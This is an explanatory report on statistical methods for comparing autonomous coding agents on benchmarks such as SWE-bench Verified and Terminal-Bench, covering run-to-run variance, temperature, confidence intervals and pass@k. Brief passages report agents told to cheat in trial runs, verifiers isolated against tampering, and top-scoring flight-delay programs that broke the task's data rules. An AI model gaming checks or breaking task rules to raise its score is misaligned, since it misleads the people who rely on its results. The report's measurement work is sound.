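# Statistical rigour in head-to-head comparisons of autonomous coding agents

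## What is compared when two coding agents are tested

An autonomous coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read files, run commands and edit code until it marks the task as finished. Developers and buyers compare these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt. The published result is usually the percentage of tasks solved. Suppose one agent solves 31 percent of a benchmark's tasks and another solves 33 percent, with each agent attempting every task once. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) uses these figures as an example of apparent progress that may not be real, since the second agent could have scored higher by chance without being any better.

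Luck is one of several things besides skill that could produce the two points:

- The same agent, run again on the same tasks, gets a different score by chance.
- The tasks happen to suit the second agent, or its model saw some of the solutions in training.
- The second agent's machine had more memory, a faster processor or a longer time limit.
- The second agent had permission to do something the first could not, such as search the web.
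- The scoring rejects some correct solutions, and more of the first agent's than the second's.

### One run from start to finish

A task is one problem in a benchmark, with its starting files, instructions and scoring rule. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces a short one from Django, a Python web framework. Django's `ModelBackend.authenticate()` function checks a user's login details. According to the issue (the bug report), the function queries the database even when the username is missing.

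A run is one complete attempt by one agent at one task. It takes place in a container, a sealed-off software environment with its own files and installed packages. Here the container holds the Django repository as it stood before anyone fixed the bug. The agent gets that code and the text of the issue, but not the tests used to score its work.

The program around the model is called the harness, or "scaffold" in some papers. It sends the model the instructions, the issue and a description of the available tools. The model answers with some text and usually a tool call, such as a command that searches the repository for the word `authenticate`. The harness executes the command in the container, adds the output to the conversation and sends it all back to the model. Bjarnason and colleagues write each step k as a context C_k, a model response G_k and a reply from the environment R_k, so a run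 of K steps is the sequence C_1, G_1, R_1, G_2, R_2, ..., G_K, R_K. Every response depends on what came before it, so two runs that open different files at the second step can end up with quite different solutions.

On the Django task, the model might find the right file, read the function, add two lines that return immediately if the username or password is missing, run some of Django's own tests and stop. (The human fix was those same two lines.) A run can also end by reaching a limit on steps, time or money. Either way, it leaves a changed repository, and the difference between the old files and the new ones is the patch.

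The verifier is whatever decides whether a run succeeded. It can be a set of tests, a scoring script, another model acting as judge, or a person. The Django task uses two sets of tests. The first set fails on the original code and passes once the bug is fixed. The second set passes both before and after a correct fix, and catches damage to the rest of the program. The run succeeds only if every test passes, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks one unrelated function scores zero, the same as an empty patch.

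### Model and harness together

In this report, "agent" means a model together with its harness. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) describes the harness as the program that controls what the model sees, which tools it can call and when the work continues. All three affect whether a bug gets fixed. The paper cites an experiment by Lewis (2026) in which changing how one harness managed the model's context, with the model and tasks held fixed, raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169.

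On the leaderboard for version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, which of two models scored higher depended on the harness. With each model in its maker's harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 0.3 points (83.4 percent in Codex CLI against 83.1 percent in Claude Code). With both in a third harness, Terminus 2, Fable 5 led by 2.2 points (80.4 percent against 78.2 percent). The leaderboard gives margins of about two points for these scores, so neither lead is secure, but a comparison of the models is still incomplete unless it specifies the harness.

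A shared harness allows two models to be compared, but only within that harness. It may still suit one model better than the other, and it is often not the harness a buyer would use. Terminus was an attempt at a neutral harness. The Terminal-Bench team built it because some harnesses, including Claude Code, did not then accept arbitrary models. They deliberately kept it simple, so the model gets a terminal window and sends it keystrokes.

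Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmark results, reports Terminal-Bench scores for combinations of model and harness for this reason. It also cautions that some harnesses set or adjust the model's reasoning effort in ways that an outside evaluator can neither correct nor fully see. A smaller problem is that Terminal-Bench's tables use the heading "Agent" for what this report calls harnesses, such as Codex CLI and Claude Code.

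### Three benchmarks

Most of the evidence about comparing coding agents comes from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench.

SWE-bench Verified is drawn from SWE-bench, a 2023 collection of 2,294 resolved issues from 12 open-source Python repositories on GitHub. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of those issues, with three engineers per issue, and kept 500. The Django task is one of them, and they are scored by the all-tests-must-pass rule described above. In late 2026 the benchmark has little room for higher scores. A table in R&D World (2026), drawn from Anthropic's own documentation, lists Fable 5 at 95.0 percent.

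OpenAI had already stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026, saying that many of its tests were faulty and that models had seen its solutions in training. Its reviewers examined 138 tasks that an older model, o3, did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 tasks. An agent that failed all 82 could score at most about 84 percent. An agent that scores 95 percent must therefore have passed most of the tasks that the reviewers thought nearly impossible to pass fairly, possibly by remembering the published fixes. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, and runs only the 484 of its 500 tasks that it could validate on its own machines. The benchmark still matters here because much of the research on repeated runs, including that of Bjarnason and colleagues, uses it.

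*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), from the data company Scale AI, was meant to be harder and less exposed to training data. It contains 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. The team published 731 of these and kept 858 back to check later for overfitting. The other 276 are commercial tasks from the private code of startups, for which the team releases only results. The reference solutions average 107.4 changed lines across 4.1 files, whereas 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need a change of only one or two lines. People also rewrote the task descriptions, adding requirements and, where it mattered, the function names that the tests expect. The scoring works as in SWE-bench Verified. Anyone reporting a score should specify which part of the benchmark it refers to, because in the original paper the best agents solved more than 40 percent of the public tasks but less than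 20 percent of the commercial ones.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro when it dropped SWE-bench Verified, but has since withdrawn the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and the company estimated after an audit that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken.

Contributors write Terminal-Bench's tasks rather than taking them from old bug fixes on GitHub. Each task is a folder with an instruction, a container environment and a test script. The tasks go well beyond repairing code, and an agent may have to produce a database snapshot, a formal proof or a CAD file. For version 3.0, the Terminal-Bench team put every proposed task through expert review and trial runs, including some by agents told to cheat. They also moved the verifier into its own container, which prevents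 many kinds of tampering with the scoring and lets them regrade stored work after fixing a test. The run instructions call for five attempts at each task, and the score is the average.

The Terminal-Bench task set keeps changing. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* page lists 80 tasks in the first version of May 2025, 89 in versions 2.0 and 2.1, 74 in version 3.0 of July 2026 and 66 in version 4.0 of August 2026. Version 4.1, current in late November 2026, has the same 66 tasks with updated verifiers. According to the Terminal-Bench team, a change in the first part of the version number means running the agents again, a change in the second means grading the stored work again, and a change in the third means the old results still stand.

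The benchmark version can change the result of a comparison. On version 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex scored 34.4 percent and Fable 5 in Claude Code scored 33.8 percent. Version 4.0 dropped eight tasks, repaired about twenty and set an eight-hour limit for every task. On that version, the same two combinations scored 37.3 and 44.5 percent. Fable 5 went from a near tie to a lead of about seven points with the same models, although the effort settings may also have differed.

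Of the three benchmarks, Terminal-Bench has the most room for higher scores. In Artificial Analysis' own tests, reported on its *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* page, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranks first with 67.2 percent. The highest score for version 4.1 on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page is 71.2 percent, from an agent called Copilot Fusion.

### What a score estimates

The usual measure on all three benchmarks is pass@1: the probability that a single run solves a task, averaged over the tasks. If p_i is the probability that one run solves task i, and there are N tasks, then

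pass@1 = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_N) / N.

The p_i can't be observed directly. A single full pass gives one success or failure per task, and the share of successes is an estimate of pass@1.

If an agent solves 62 of 100 tasks, that score is partly due to chance, like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a weighted coin. A coin that lands heads 62 percent of the time could easily give 58 or 67 heads. The standard error is the typical size of this chance error. For a proportion p from n independent tries, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.62 × 0.38/100) ≈ 0.049, or about 4.9 percentage points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks, because n is under the square root.

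A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. If the whole study were repeated many times and a 95 percent interval computed each time, about 95 percent of those intervals would contain the true value. With a reasonably large number of tasks, the interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, so the agent with 62 successes in a hundred tasks has a wide interval, from 52.5 to 71.5 percent.

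The formula treats the tasks as a sample from a larger supply of similar ones, so its error includes the luck of which tasks ended up in the benchmark. Published margins may not include this. Snorkel AI gives Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code 64.8 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, plus or minus 3.1, and describes the margin as reflecting variation between runs. That margin doesn't cover how much the score would change on another, equally good set of 66 tasks.

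A difference between two agents is statistically significant if equally good agents would rarely show a difference at least that large. By convention, "rarely" means less than 5 percent of the time. A significant difference can still be too small to matter, and failing to find one does not show that the agents are equally good.

The scores of 31 and 33 percent amount to 155 and 165 solved tasks on a benchmark of 500, the size of SWE-bench Verified. Each score has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(2.1² + 2.1²), or about 3 points, which is larger than the two-point difference between the agents. Two equally good agents would score at least two points apart about half the time.

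This rough calculation is too pessimistic because it treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of tasks, although both agents attempted the same 500. A paired comparison, which takes the difference between the agents on each task, can often detect a smaller gap. The calculation is also too optimistic because it accounts only for chance. If the second agent had twice as much time as the first, using a benchmark of 50,000 tasks would make the standard error very small but would not reduce the unfair advantage.

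## How much identical runs differ

An agent can score differently when it runs again on the same tasks. Reinforcement learning researchers documented this kind of variation years before coding agents existed. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, for example to make a simulated robot run forward. Training involves a lot of chance because the program's neural network starts with random values and the program tries actions partly at random. A random seed is the number that starts the computer's random number generator, so training the same program with a new seed produces a different series of chance events.

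### Lessons from reinforcement learning

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained the TRPO algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The averages looked like the results of two different algorithms. A t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the scatter around them, gave a p-value of 0.0016. This means that if there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 0.16 percent of the time, far below the usual threshold of 5 percent.

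There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and some of them will separate the high-scoring runs from the low-scoring ones by chance. So the experiment shows that five runs a side can produce a false difference, but not how often. At the time, few papers used more than five runs. Henderson and colleagues found papers that averaged fewer than five, and papers that reported only their best few runs. Islam, Henderson and colleagues (2017) noted in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* that several codebases included code for finding the best seed.

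Henderson and colleagues also ran three public implementations of TRPO with the same settings. On HalfCheetah, the average rewards were 1,939, 834 and 205. The name "TRPO" therefore didn't fully describe what was run, just as a model's name doesn't fully describe a coding agent, which also includes a harness.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, measured how often such tests go wrong. They began by training the same code in two groups of five seeds and comparing the groups as if they were different algorithms. Two methods found a significant difference. A t-test gave a p-value of 0.031, and a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed runs, put the difference between 259 and 1,564 points of reward.

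To see how often identical runs appear to differ, Colas and colleagues took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two groups at random and tested for a difference. A test at the 5 percent level should find a difference in about 5 percent of these draws. With five runs per group, the bootstrap test found one in about 10 percent, and the t-test in somewhat more than 5 percent. Five runs are too few to show how an algorithm's scores are distributed, and these scores seemed to have two peaks. They advise against using the bootstrap test with fewer than 20 runs.

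Small samples also hide real differences. In another comparison, two variants of an algorithm averaged 3,523 and 4,905 over five seeds each, but the difference was not significant in a t-test (p = 0.1). The researchers calculated that the test would miss a true difference of that size about half the time. With ten seeds each, the p-value fell to 0.0037. A small pilot study can also underestimate the scatter, since a standard deviation from five runs is about 6 percent too low on average and can easily be 40 percent too low.

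Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, looked at benchmarks made of many tasks, such as a collection of Atari video games. Training had become so expensive that researchers often did only a few runs per game, and then compared mean or median scores without an error margin. The team ran several algorithms 100 times each on one such benchmark, Atari 100k, so they could check what a comparison of a few runs would have shown. The mean and the median have their own problems, as Google's *RLiable* (2021) explains. A few unusual games can dominate the mean, while the median can stay the same even if almost half the games score zero. Agarwal and colleagues recommended three alternatives:

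- The interquartile mean drops the lowest quarter and the highest quarter of all scores and averages the rest.
- A stratified bootstrap interval resamples the runs of each task separately, so every resampled dataset has the same tasks and the same number of runs per task.
- The probability of improvement is the chance that a random run of one algorithm beats a random run of another on the same task, averaged over tasks.

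### From training seeds to coding agents

With coding agents, as in reinforcement learning, a few runs can suggest a difference that doesn't exist or miss a real one. But the variation has a different source, because each new seed in reinforcement learning trains a new program, while a company trains a coding model once and every run uses that same model. *Let's Play Again* (2019) is a closer parallel because it studied how much the scores of a single trained game-playing model vary. If the company trained its coding model again from scratch, the result might be better or worse, but buyers only get the existing version.

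Chance events are also harder to control. Many hosted models don't accept a seed. Agarwal and colleagues point out that even when a program does accept one, the seed may not determine everything. For this reason, *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) examined other sources of randomness one at a time. A hosting company can also change its software build, machine load or request routing, and the person running the benchmark may never know.

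Even if fixing the seed made runs perfectly repeatable, one seed's score could still differ from the agent's average. An agent that scores 33 percent with seed 7 would score 33 percent every time with that seed, but it might average 31 percent over other seeds.

The interquartile mean is of little use when every run either passes or fails. Suppose 62 of 100 runs pass, so the scores are 38 zeros and 62 ones. Dropping the lowest 25 and the highest 25 leaves 13 zeros and 37 ones, which gives 74 percent. For any pass rate p between 25 and 75 percent, the interquartile mean is 2p − 0.5, so it adds no information beyond the pass rate. For pass rates above 75 percent, it is always 100 percent, so an agent that passes 76 percent of its runs gets the same score as one that passes 95 percent.

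The probability of improvement has a similar limitation. If a tie counts as half a win, this probability equals 0.5 plus half the difference in pass@1, so an agent at 33 percent would have a 51 percent probability of improvement over an agent at 31 percent. The stratified bootstrap can still be used, because it works with any kind of score, including passes and failures.

### 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified

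Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus made the largest direct measurement of this variation in coding agents. They tested three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized general model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from Mistral. Each model ran in two harnesses, nano-agent and R2E-Gym. The researchers wrote nano-agent themselves, so no model could have trained with it. R2E-Gym was part of DeepSWE-preview's training.

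They also ran each combination at two temperatures, the one the model's developers suggest and 0. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. At each step the model computes a score z for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the probability of choosing token i is proportional to exp(z_i/T), where T is the temperature. With only two tokens, scored 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a 73 percent chance at temperature 1 and an 88 percent chance at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the model always takes the token with the highest score.

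Three models, two harnesses and two temperatures make 12 configurations. Each configuration made ten passes over the 500 tasks, for 60,000 runs and 1.88 million tool calls. The table gives the average score over the ten passes, in percent, and the standard deviation across passes.

| Model and harness | Suggested temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
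| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The gap between a configuration's best and worst pass ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent scored from 28.8 to 32.4 percent at its suggested temperature. Bjarnason and colleagues cite Shen and colleagues (2026), who found a median standard deviation of 1.2 points on the same benchmark.

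With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two passes by the same agent will differ by at least two points about a third of the time. Two equally skilled agents could therefore produce the scores of 31 and 33 percent in the earlier example. But chance explains little of the largest gaps in the table. Devstral-2 solved almost twice as many tasks in nano-agent as in R2E-Gym, and one pass of each would have been enough to show that difference.

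The size of the variation depends on how many tasks could go either way. If p_i is the probability that a run solves task i, and the runs are independent, the standard deviation of a full pass over N tasks is

√(p_1(1 − p_1) + p_2(1 − p_2) + … + p_N(1 − p_N)) / N.

Tasks that the agent always or never solves contribute nothing to this sum, and tasks it solves half the time contribute the most. If DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had the same 34.4 percent chance on every task, its standard deviation would be 2.1 points. The observed standard deviation of 1.5 points implies about half as much variance, so the agent must consistently solve some tasks and consistently fail others. Many tasks are still in between, since over five runs the agent solved 52.9 percent of the tasks at least once but only 15.5 percent every time.

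Individual test results can change a lot between identical runs even when the overall score is steady. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five identical runs with GLM-5.1, a mid-range model chosen so that any variation would show. The overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. But of 32 test points, 15 passed every time, one failed every time, and the other 16 changed from run to run.

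### How two identical runs separate

Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs to find the first token at which they differed. Runs still diverged at temperature 0, but later than at temperature 1. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median first difference was at the fifth token at temperature 1, about 0.5 percent of the way through the run, and at the 56th token at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B in the same harness, it was at the ninth token at temperature 1 and the 32nd at temperature 0.

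One of their examples is another Django task. The agent had to change `Paginator`, a class that divides a long list into pages, so that a program could loop over the pages directly. Qwen3-32B attempted the task twice in nano-agent at temperature 0, and the first 93 tokens were identical. At token 94, one run continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code".

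The first run then searched only one file, the right one, but the agent inserted the new method in the wrong place. This broke the Python syntax, and the run failed. The second run searched the whole directory, looked at more of the code, put the method in the right place and passed. The researchers describe this as a small difference in wording that grew into a different outcome. Two runs can't show that the wording caused the failure, though it is plausible because every later token depends on the earlier ones. The agent might have found the right place on another try from the same wording. Testing the explanation would require restarting the agent many times from each version of token 94 and comparing the pass rates.

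The position of the first difference has a similar limitation, because two runs can use different words and still do the same work. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to produce more variation because small differences have more time to grow, but they did not test this. They also left out harnesses that shorten or summarise old parts of the conversation, as many commercial coding tools do, and it is unknown how much variation this adds.

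### Why temperature 0 is not a remedy

A model that always takes the highest-scoring token can still give different answers to the same prompt, because the scores change slightly between runs. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each step, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100 because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101.

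A language model computes a score for each possible next token by adding up a very large number of small terms. The hardware splits this work into parallel pieces, and the split can depend on the type of chip and on the batch, the group of requests the server is processing together. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different scores at busy and quiet times. The highest-scoring token usually stays the same, but when the top two are almost tied, a tiny change can reverse their order, and the model then continues from different text. A coding agent generates thousands of tokens in a run, so near-ties are likely. The agent's tools can also behave differently, for example when a slow command hits a time limit in one run but not in another.

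In the table above, the standard deviation rose at temperature 0 in four of the six pairs and fell in none, so the setting can't be relied on to make one pass sufficient. This does not prove that temperature 0 makes scores less stable, because ten passes give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argues against lowering the temperature even if it did make a model's answers repeatable. He splits the variance of a score on one question into two parts. One part, Var(x), comes from which questions the benchmark happens to include. The other, E[σ²], comes from the chance in the model's answers. For n questions, the variance of the average score is

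(Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n.

Asking each question K times and averaging the answers divides the second part by K but leaves the first part alone.

In Miller's first example, the questions are true or false, and the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 1, the variance from the choice of questions, Var(x), is 1/12 and the variance from randomness in the model's answers is 1/6, for a total of 1/4 with one answer per question. Extra runs can remove up to two thirds of that total. At temperature 0, the model gets a question right if that probability was above one half and wrong otherwise. Its answers no longer vary between runs, but Var(x) rises to 1/4, so the total is the same and extra runs can't reduce it.

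His second example shows that the average can change too. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the average score is 2/3 at temperature 1 and 3/4 at temperature 0. The lower temperature makes the model look better than it is in normal use. Miller advises leaving the temperature alone and asking each question several times, unless the aim is to study the model at the new temperature.

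Miller's examples use single-token answers, but Bjarnason and colleagues measured the same problem in coding agents. At temperature 0, DeepSWE-preview lost 11.0 points in nano-agent and 15.2 points in R2E-Gym, so R2E-Gym went from three points ahead to 1.2 points behind. Devstral-2 hardly changed. Setting both agents to temperature 0 would therefore severely handicap some models and barely affect others.

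### One task, 52 runs per agent

Luck affects the result more when a team uses an agent for one job than in a full pass, where good and bad luck partly cancel out over hundreds of tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied the single-job case by giving many agents the same machine-learning task repeatedly.

The agent starts with a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, using eight facts such as the airline and the departure time. The agent may change the training code and run up to 40 experiments, within a limit on computing time. The researchers test the finished program on a million flights the agent has never seen. The score is the AUC, the probability that the program ranks a random late flight above a random punctual one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the starting code scores 0.7148.

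The main study paired each of three harnesses (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with each of two models (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash). Each of these six agents did the task 52 times with the same data, prompt, computing budget and type of machine. Of the 312 runs, 302 followed the task's data rules, and the figures here come from those 302 unless stated otherwise.

The average scores of the six agents ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095. The median standard deviation among runs of a single agent was 0.0107, which is larger than that spread. Across all 312 runs, two runs of the same agent differed by 0.0147 on average. Scoring and training explain very little of this difference. The scoring error is about 0.0005 with a million test flights, and retraining a finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002. The runs differed because the same agent wrote different programs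 in different runs. Runs that used more of their computing budget tended to score higher, but this doesn't show that forcing an agent to use more would help.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka then asked what a smaller study would have found. For pairs of agents that used the same model, they repeatedly drew three runs from each agent and compared the averages. The agent with the lower average over all its runs came out ahead in 28 to 44 percent of the draws, depending on the pair, compared with the 50 percent expected from a coin toss.

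A short calculation gives almost the same figures. With DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, pi averaged 0.7456 with a standard deviation of 0.0125, and OpenCode averaged 0.7403 with a standard deviation of 0.0096. The standard error of the difference between two three-run averages is √((0.0125² + 0.0096²)/3), or about 0.0091. The true gap of 0.0053 is 0.58 standard errors, so, assuming a normal distribution, the weaker agent would come out ahead in about 28 percent of three-run comparisons. For pi and Hermes, which were 0.0015 apart, the same calculation gives 44 percent.

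The researchers had already compared six harnesses on six hosted models, running each agent (a harness paired with a model) three times. For four of the models, the gap between the best and worst harness was only 1.0 to 1.3 times the typical gap between an agent's best and worst runs. If all six agents were equally good, chance alone would give a ratio of about 0.9.

The task can still show real differences. When the researchers replaced GLM-5.3 Flash with the larger GLM-5.3, again with 52 runs per harness, the average score rose by 0.0091, or 7.1 standard errors. But a comparison of one run of each model would still have favoured the smaller one 28 percent of the time.

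Two things limit how far these results apply. First, the three harnesses in the main study had the highest averages in part of the earlier comparison, so it isn't surprising that they scored close together. Including a weak agent would have made the spread of averages larger than the run-to-run variation. Second, the study used a single task, so it can't show how the agents compare on other work or how much a score over hundreds of tasks would vary. When the researchers tested the same programs on flights from the following year, the run-to-run standard deviation fell to 0.0060, but the spread between agents fell further, to 0.0021.

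### Repeated runs of frontier agents

The best configuration in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 63.8 percent of SWE-bench Verified, well below the 95.0 percent solved by Fable 5, a current frontier model. Scores have less room to vary near the top of a benchmark. Over 500 independent task runs, the standard deviation of the overall score is at most about 1.0 point for an agent that averages 95 percent, but can reach 2.1 points for one that averages 34.4 percent. The gaps between the best agents are also smaller, however, so a one-point lead near the top is no more reliable than a two-point lead lower down.

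*EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) includes repeated runs of several 2026 frontier models on a benchmark of 32 web applications. For each application, the agent receives ten requests in a row, building on its own earlier work, and a second AI agent tests the result in a browser. All the models used the same harness, OpenHands. The researchers ran the full benchmark three times for the Anthropic and OpenAI models. The main score, Grade, ranges from 0 to 1.

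| Model | Average Grade | Standard deviation over three passes |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.694 | 0.004 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.622 | 0.007 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.608 | 0.023 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.607 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.488 | 0.032 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.377 | 0.014 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.277 | 0.043 |

The scores of Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 differ by 0.001, far less than either model's scores vary between runs. Run-to-run chance is unlikely to explain Fable 5's much larger lead of 0.072 over GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3 scored 0.684, which is 0.010 below Fable 5, but it ran only once, and Nukrai and colleagues decline to rank the two.

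Three passes are too few to show whether Fable 5 is unusually consistent. The published standard deviations are also about 18 percent too low, because the formula used divides by the number of passes rather than by one less. After this correction, and assuming that scores follow a bell curve, Fable 5's true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 0.003 to 0.03. The upper end is close to the corrected figure for Sonnet 4.6.

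Grade can also increase the variation because it multiplies each request's score by the lowest score on any earlier request in the same application. An agent that half fails the first of ten requests and completes the rest perfectly gets a Grade of 0.50, while one that half fails only the last gets 0.95. The browser tests also add some variation. People agreed with 87.7 percent of the 300 verdicts they checked.

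Another estimate comes from Claude Opus 5.5's Terminal-Bench score, which had a margin of 3.1 points based on the benchmark's usual five runs per task. If that margin is a 95 percent interval, a single pass over the 66 tasks would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. That is more than twice the typical figure in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, mainly because Terminal-Bench has far fewer tasks. Testing a stronger model therefore does not make single passes more reliable if the model needs a harder benchmark that is also much smaller.

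*AgentSWE* (2026) reports much larger figures. Five evaluations of the same starting agent on each benchmark had a standard deviation of 14.5 points on Terminal-Bench and 7.8 on OSWorld, which tests computer use. If tasks passed or failed independently, the standard deviation on 89 tasks, the size of Terminal-Bench 2.1, would be at most 5.3 points. A figure of 14.5 suggests either a very small set of tasks, around a dozen or fewer, or a problem that affected many tasks at once, such as an overloaded model server. Adding tasks would reduce the variation in the first case but not much in the second.

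Some measurements are far steadier. *SWE-NFI* (2026) tests whether agents can improve qualities such as a program's speed without changing what the program does. Over five repeats, Claude Code's improvement score averaged 13.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the Aider harness with GPT-4.1 averaged 13.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Mini-SWE with GPT-4.1 scored 0.0 every time. Mini-SWE with DeepSeek varied more, with standard deviations of 1.4 for its improvement score and 3.1 for the share of its runs that produced valid output.

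## Writing down the claim before any run

Whether agent A beats agent B can depend on how "beats" is defined. Suppose A has a 50 percent chance of solving any task on each attempt, while B always solves the same 45 percent of tasks and never solves the rest. With one attempt per task, A wins by five points. With five attempts, where one success is enough, A solves about 97 percent of the tasks and B still solves 45 percent. If all five attempts must succeed, A solves only about 3 percent and B solves 45 percent. Either developer could truthfully claim to have won, and a team that picks its measure after seeing the scores can mislead itself in the same way.

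### These tasks or tasks like them

A claim can be about the tasks in the benchmark or about the wider class of work they represent. According to *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026), the fixed set of tasks is the right target when the benchmark itself is of interest, for example when someone compares two models on the same published problems. Anyone repeating the evaluation would use the same tasks, so the choice of tasks adds no error. For claims about the wider class, the tasks are treated as a random sample from it, as in Miller's variance formula, so the error also includes variation from sampling them.

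The standard error depends on whether the claim is about the benchmark's own tasks or all similar tasks. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym averaged 34.4 percent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between passes. For a claim about those 500 tasks, the standard error is 1.5 points with one pass and about 0.5 with the average of ten. For a claim about all similar tasks, it is 2.1 points with one pass and 1.6 with ten. More passes could never bring it below about 1.5 points, because that part is due to the choice of tasks.

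Even the larger figure only applies to tasks of the same kind. No standard error calculated from SWE-bench Verified's open-source Python projects accounts for how results might differ on a company's Java code.

A developer checking whether a new version of an agent is better than the old one may need only the narrower claim, while a buyer usually needs the wider one. In *DeltaSelect*, Conn (2026) describes a way to pick a few informative tasks from a larger benchmark for comparing versions, and warns that the result doesn't show how either version would do on unseen tasks.

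### One attempt or several

If p_i is the probability that one run solves task i, then pass@k is the average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. Pass^k is the average over tasks of p_i^k, the chance that all k runs succeed. Both equal pass@1 when k = 1.

Bjarnason and colleagues estimate both from m runs per task, of which c_i succeed on task i:

pass@k = (1/N) × Σ [1 − C(m − c_i, k) / C(m, k)]

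pass^k = (1/N) × Σ [C(c_i, k) / C(m, k)]

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a. Suppose an agent solves a task in four of ten runs. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten, and six of them contain only failures, so the task contributes 246/252, or 97.6 percent, to pass@5. Only four runs succeeded, so no choice of five contains only successes, and the task contributes nothing to pass^5.

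DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4 percent, a pass@5 of 52.9 percent and a pass^5 of 15.5 percent. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the figures were 63.5, 76.2 and 49.1 percent. Agents with similar averages can differ much more over several attempts. At temperature 0, Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym was only one point above DeepSWE-preview on pass@1, at 35.4 percent, but more than seven points above it on pass@5, at about 60.3 percent.

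Pass^k suits an agent that does the same kind of job unattended every night, where each failure causes trouble. Pass@k suits work where someone can easily recognise a successful attempt and discard the others. Benchmarks use hidden tests for this, but a developer fixing a new bug has no such tests and may pick the wrong patch. Pass@k is therefore an upper limit on the developer's success rate with k attempts.

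### Finding a good result without ranking the agents

In the flight-delay task, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka measured what a team would gain by running an agent several times and keeping one result. Under their policy, the team first rejects any program that breaks the data rules. It then keeps the program with the best score on a labelled evaluation set that the agents were allowed to use, and tests it on the hidden flights.

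With three attempts, the median AUC of the delivered program rose from 0.7412 to 0.7493, a gain of 0.0081 (95 percent interval 0.0063 to 0.0098). With ten attempts, the gain was 0.0136. Extra attempts mostly protect against a bad run. Going from one attempt to ten raised the 5th percentile by 0.0240 but the 95th by only 0.0076.

The order of the steps matters because the seven highest scores among the 312 runs all came from programs that broke the rules. A team that sorted by score first would most likely have picked one of those programs.

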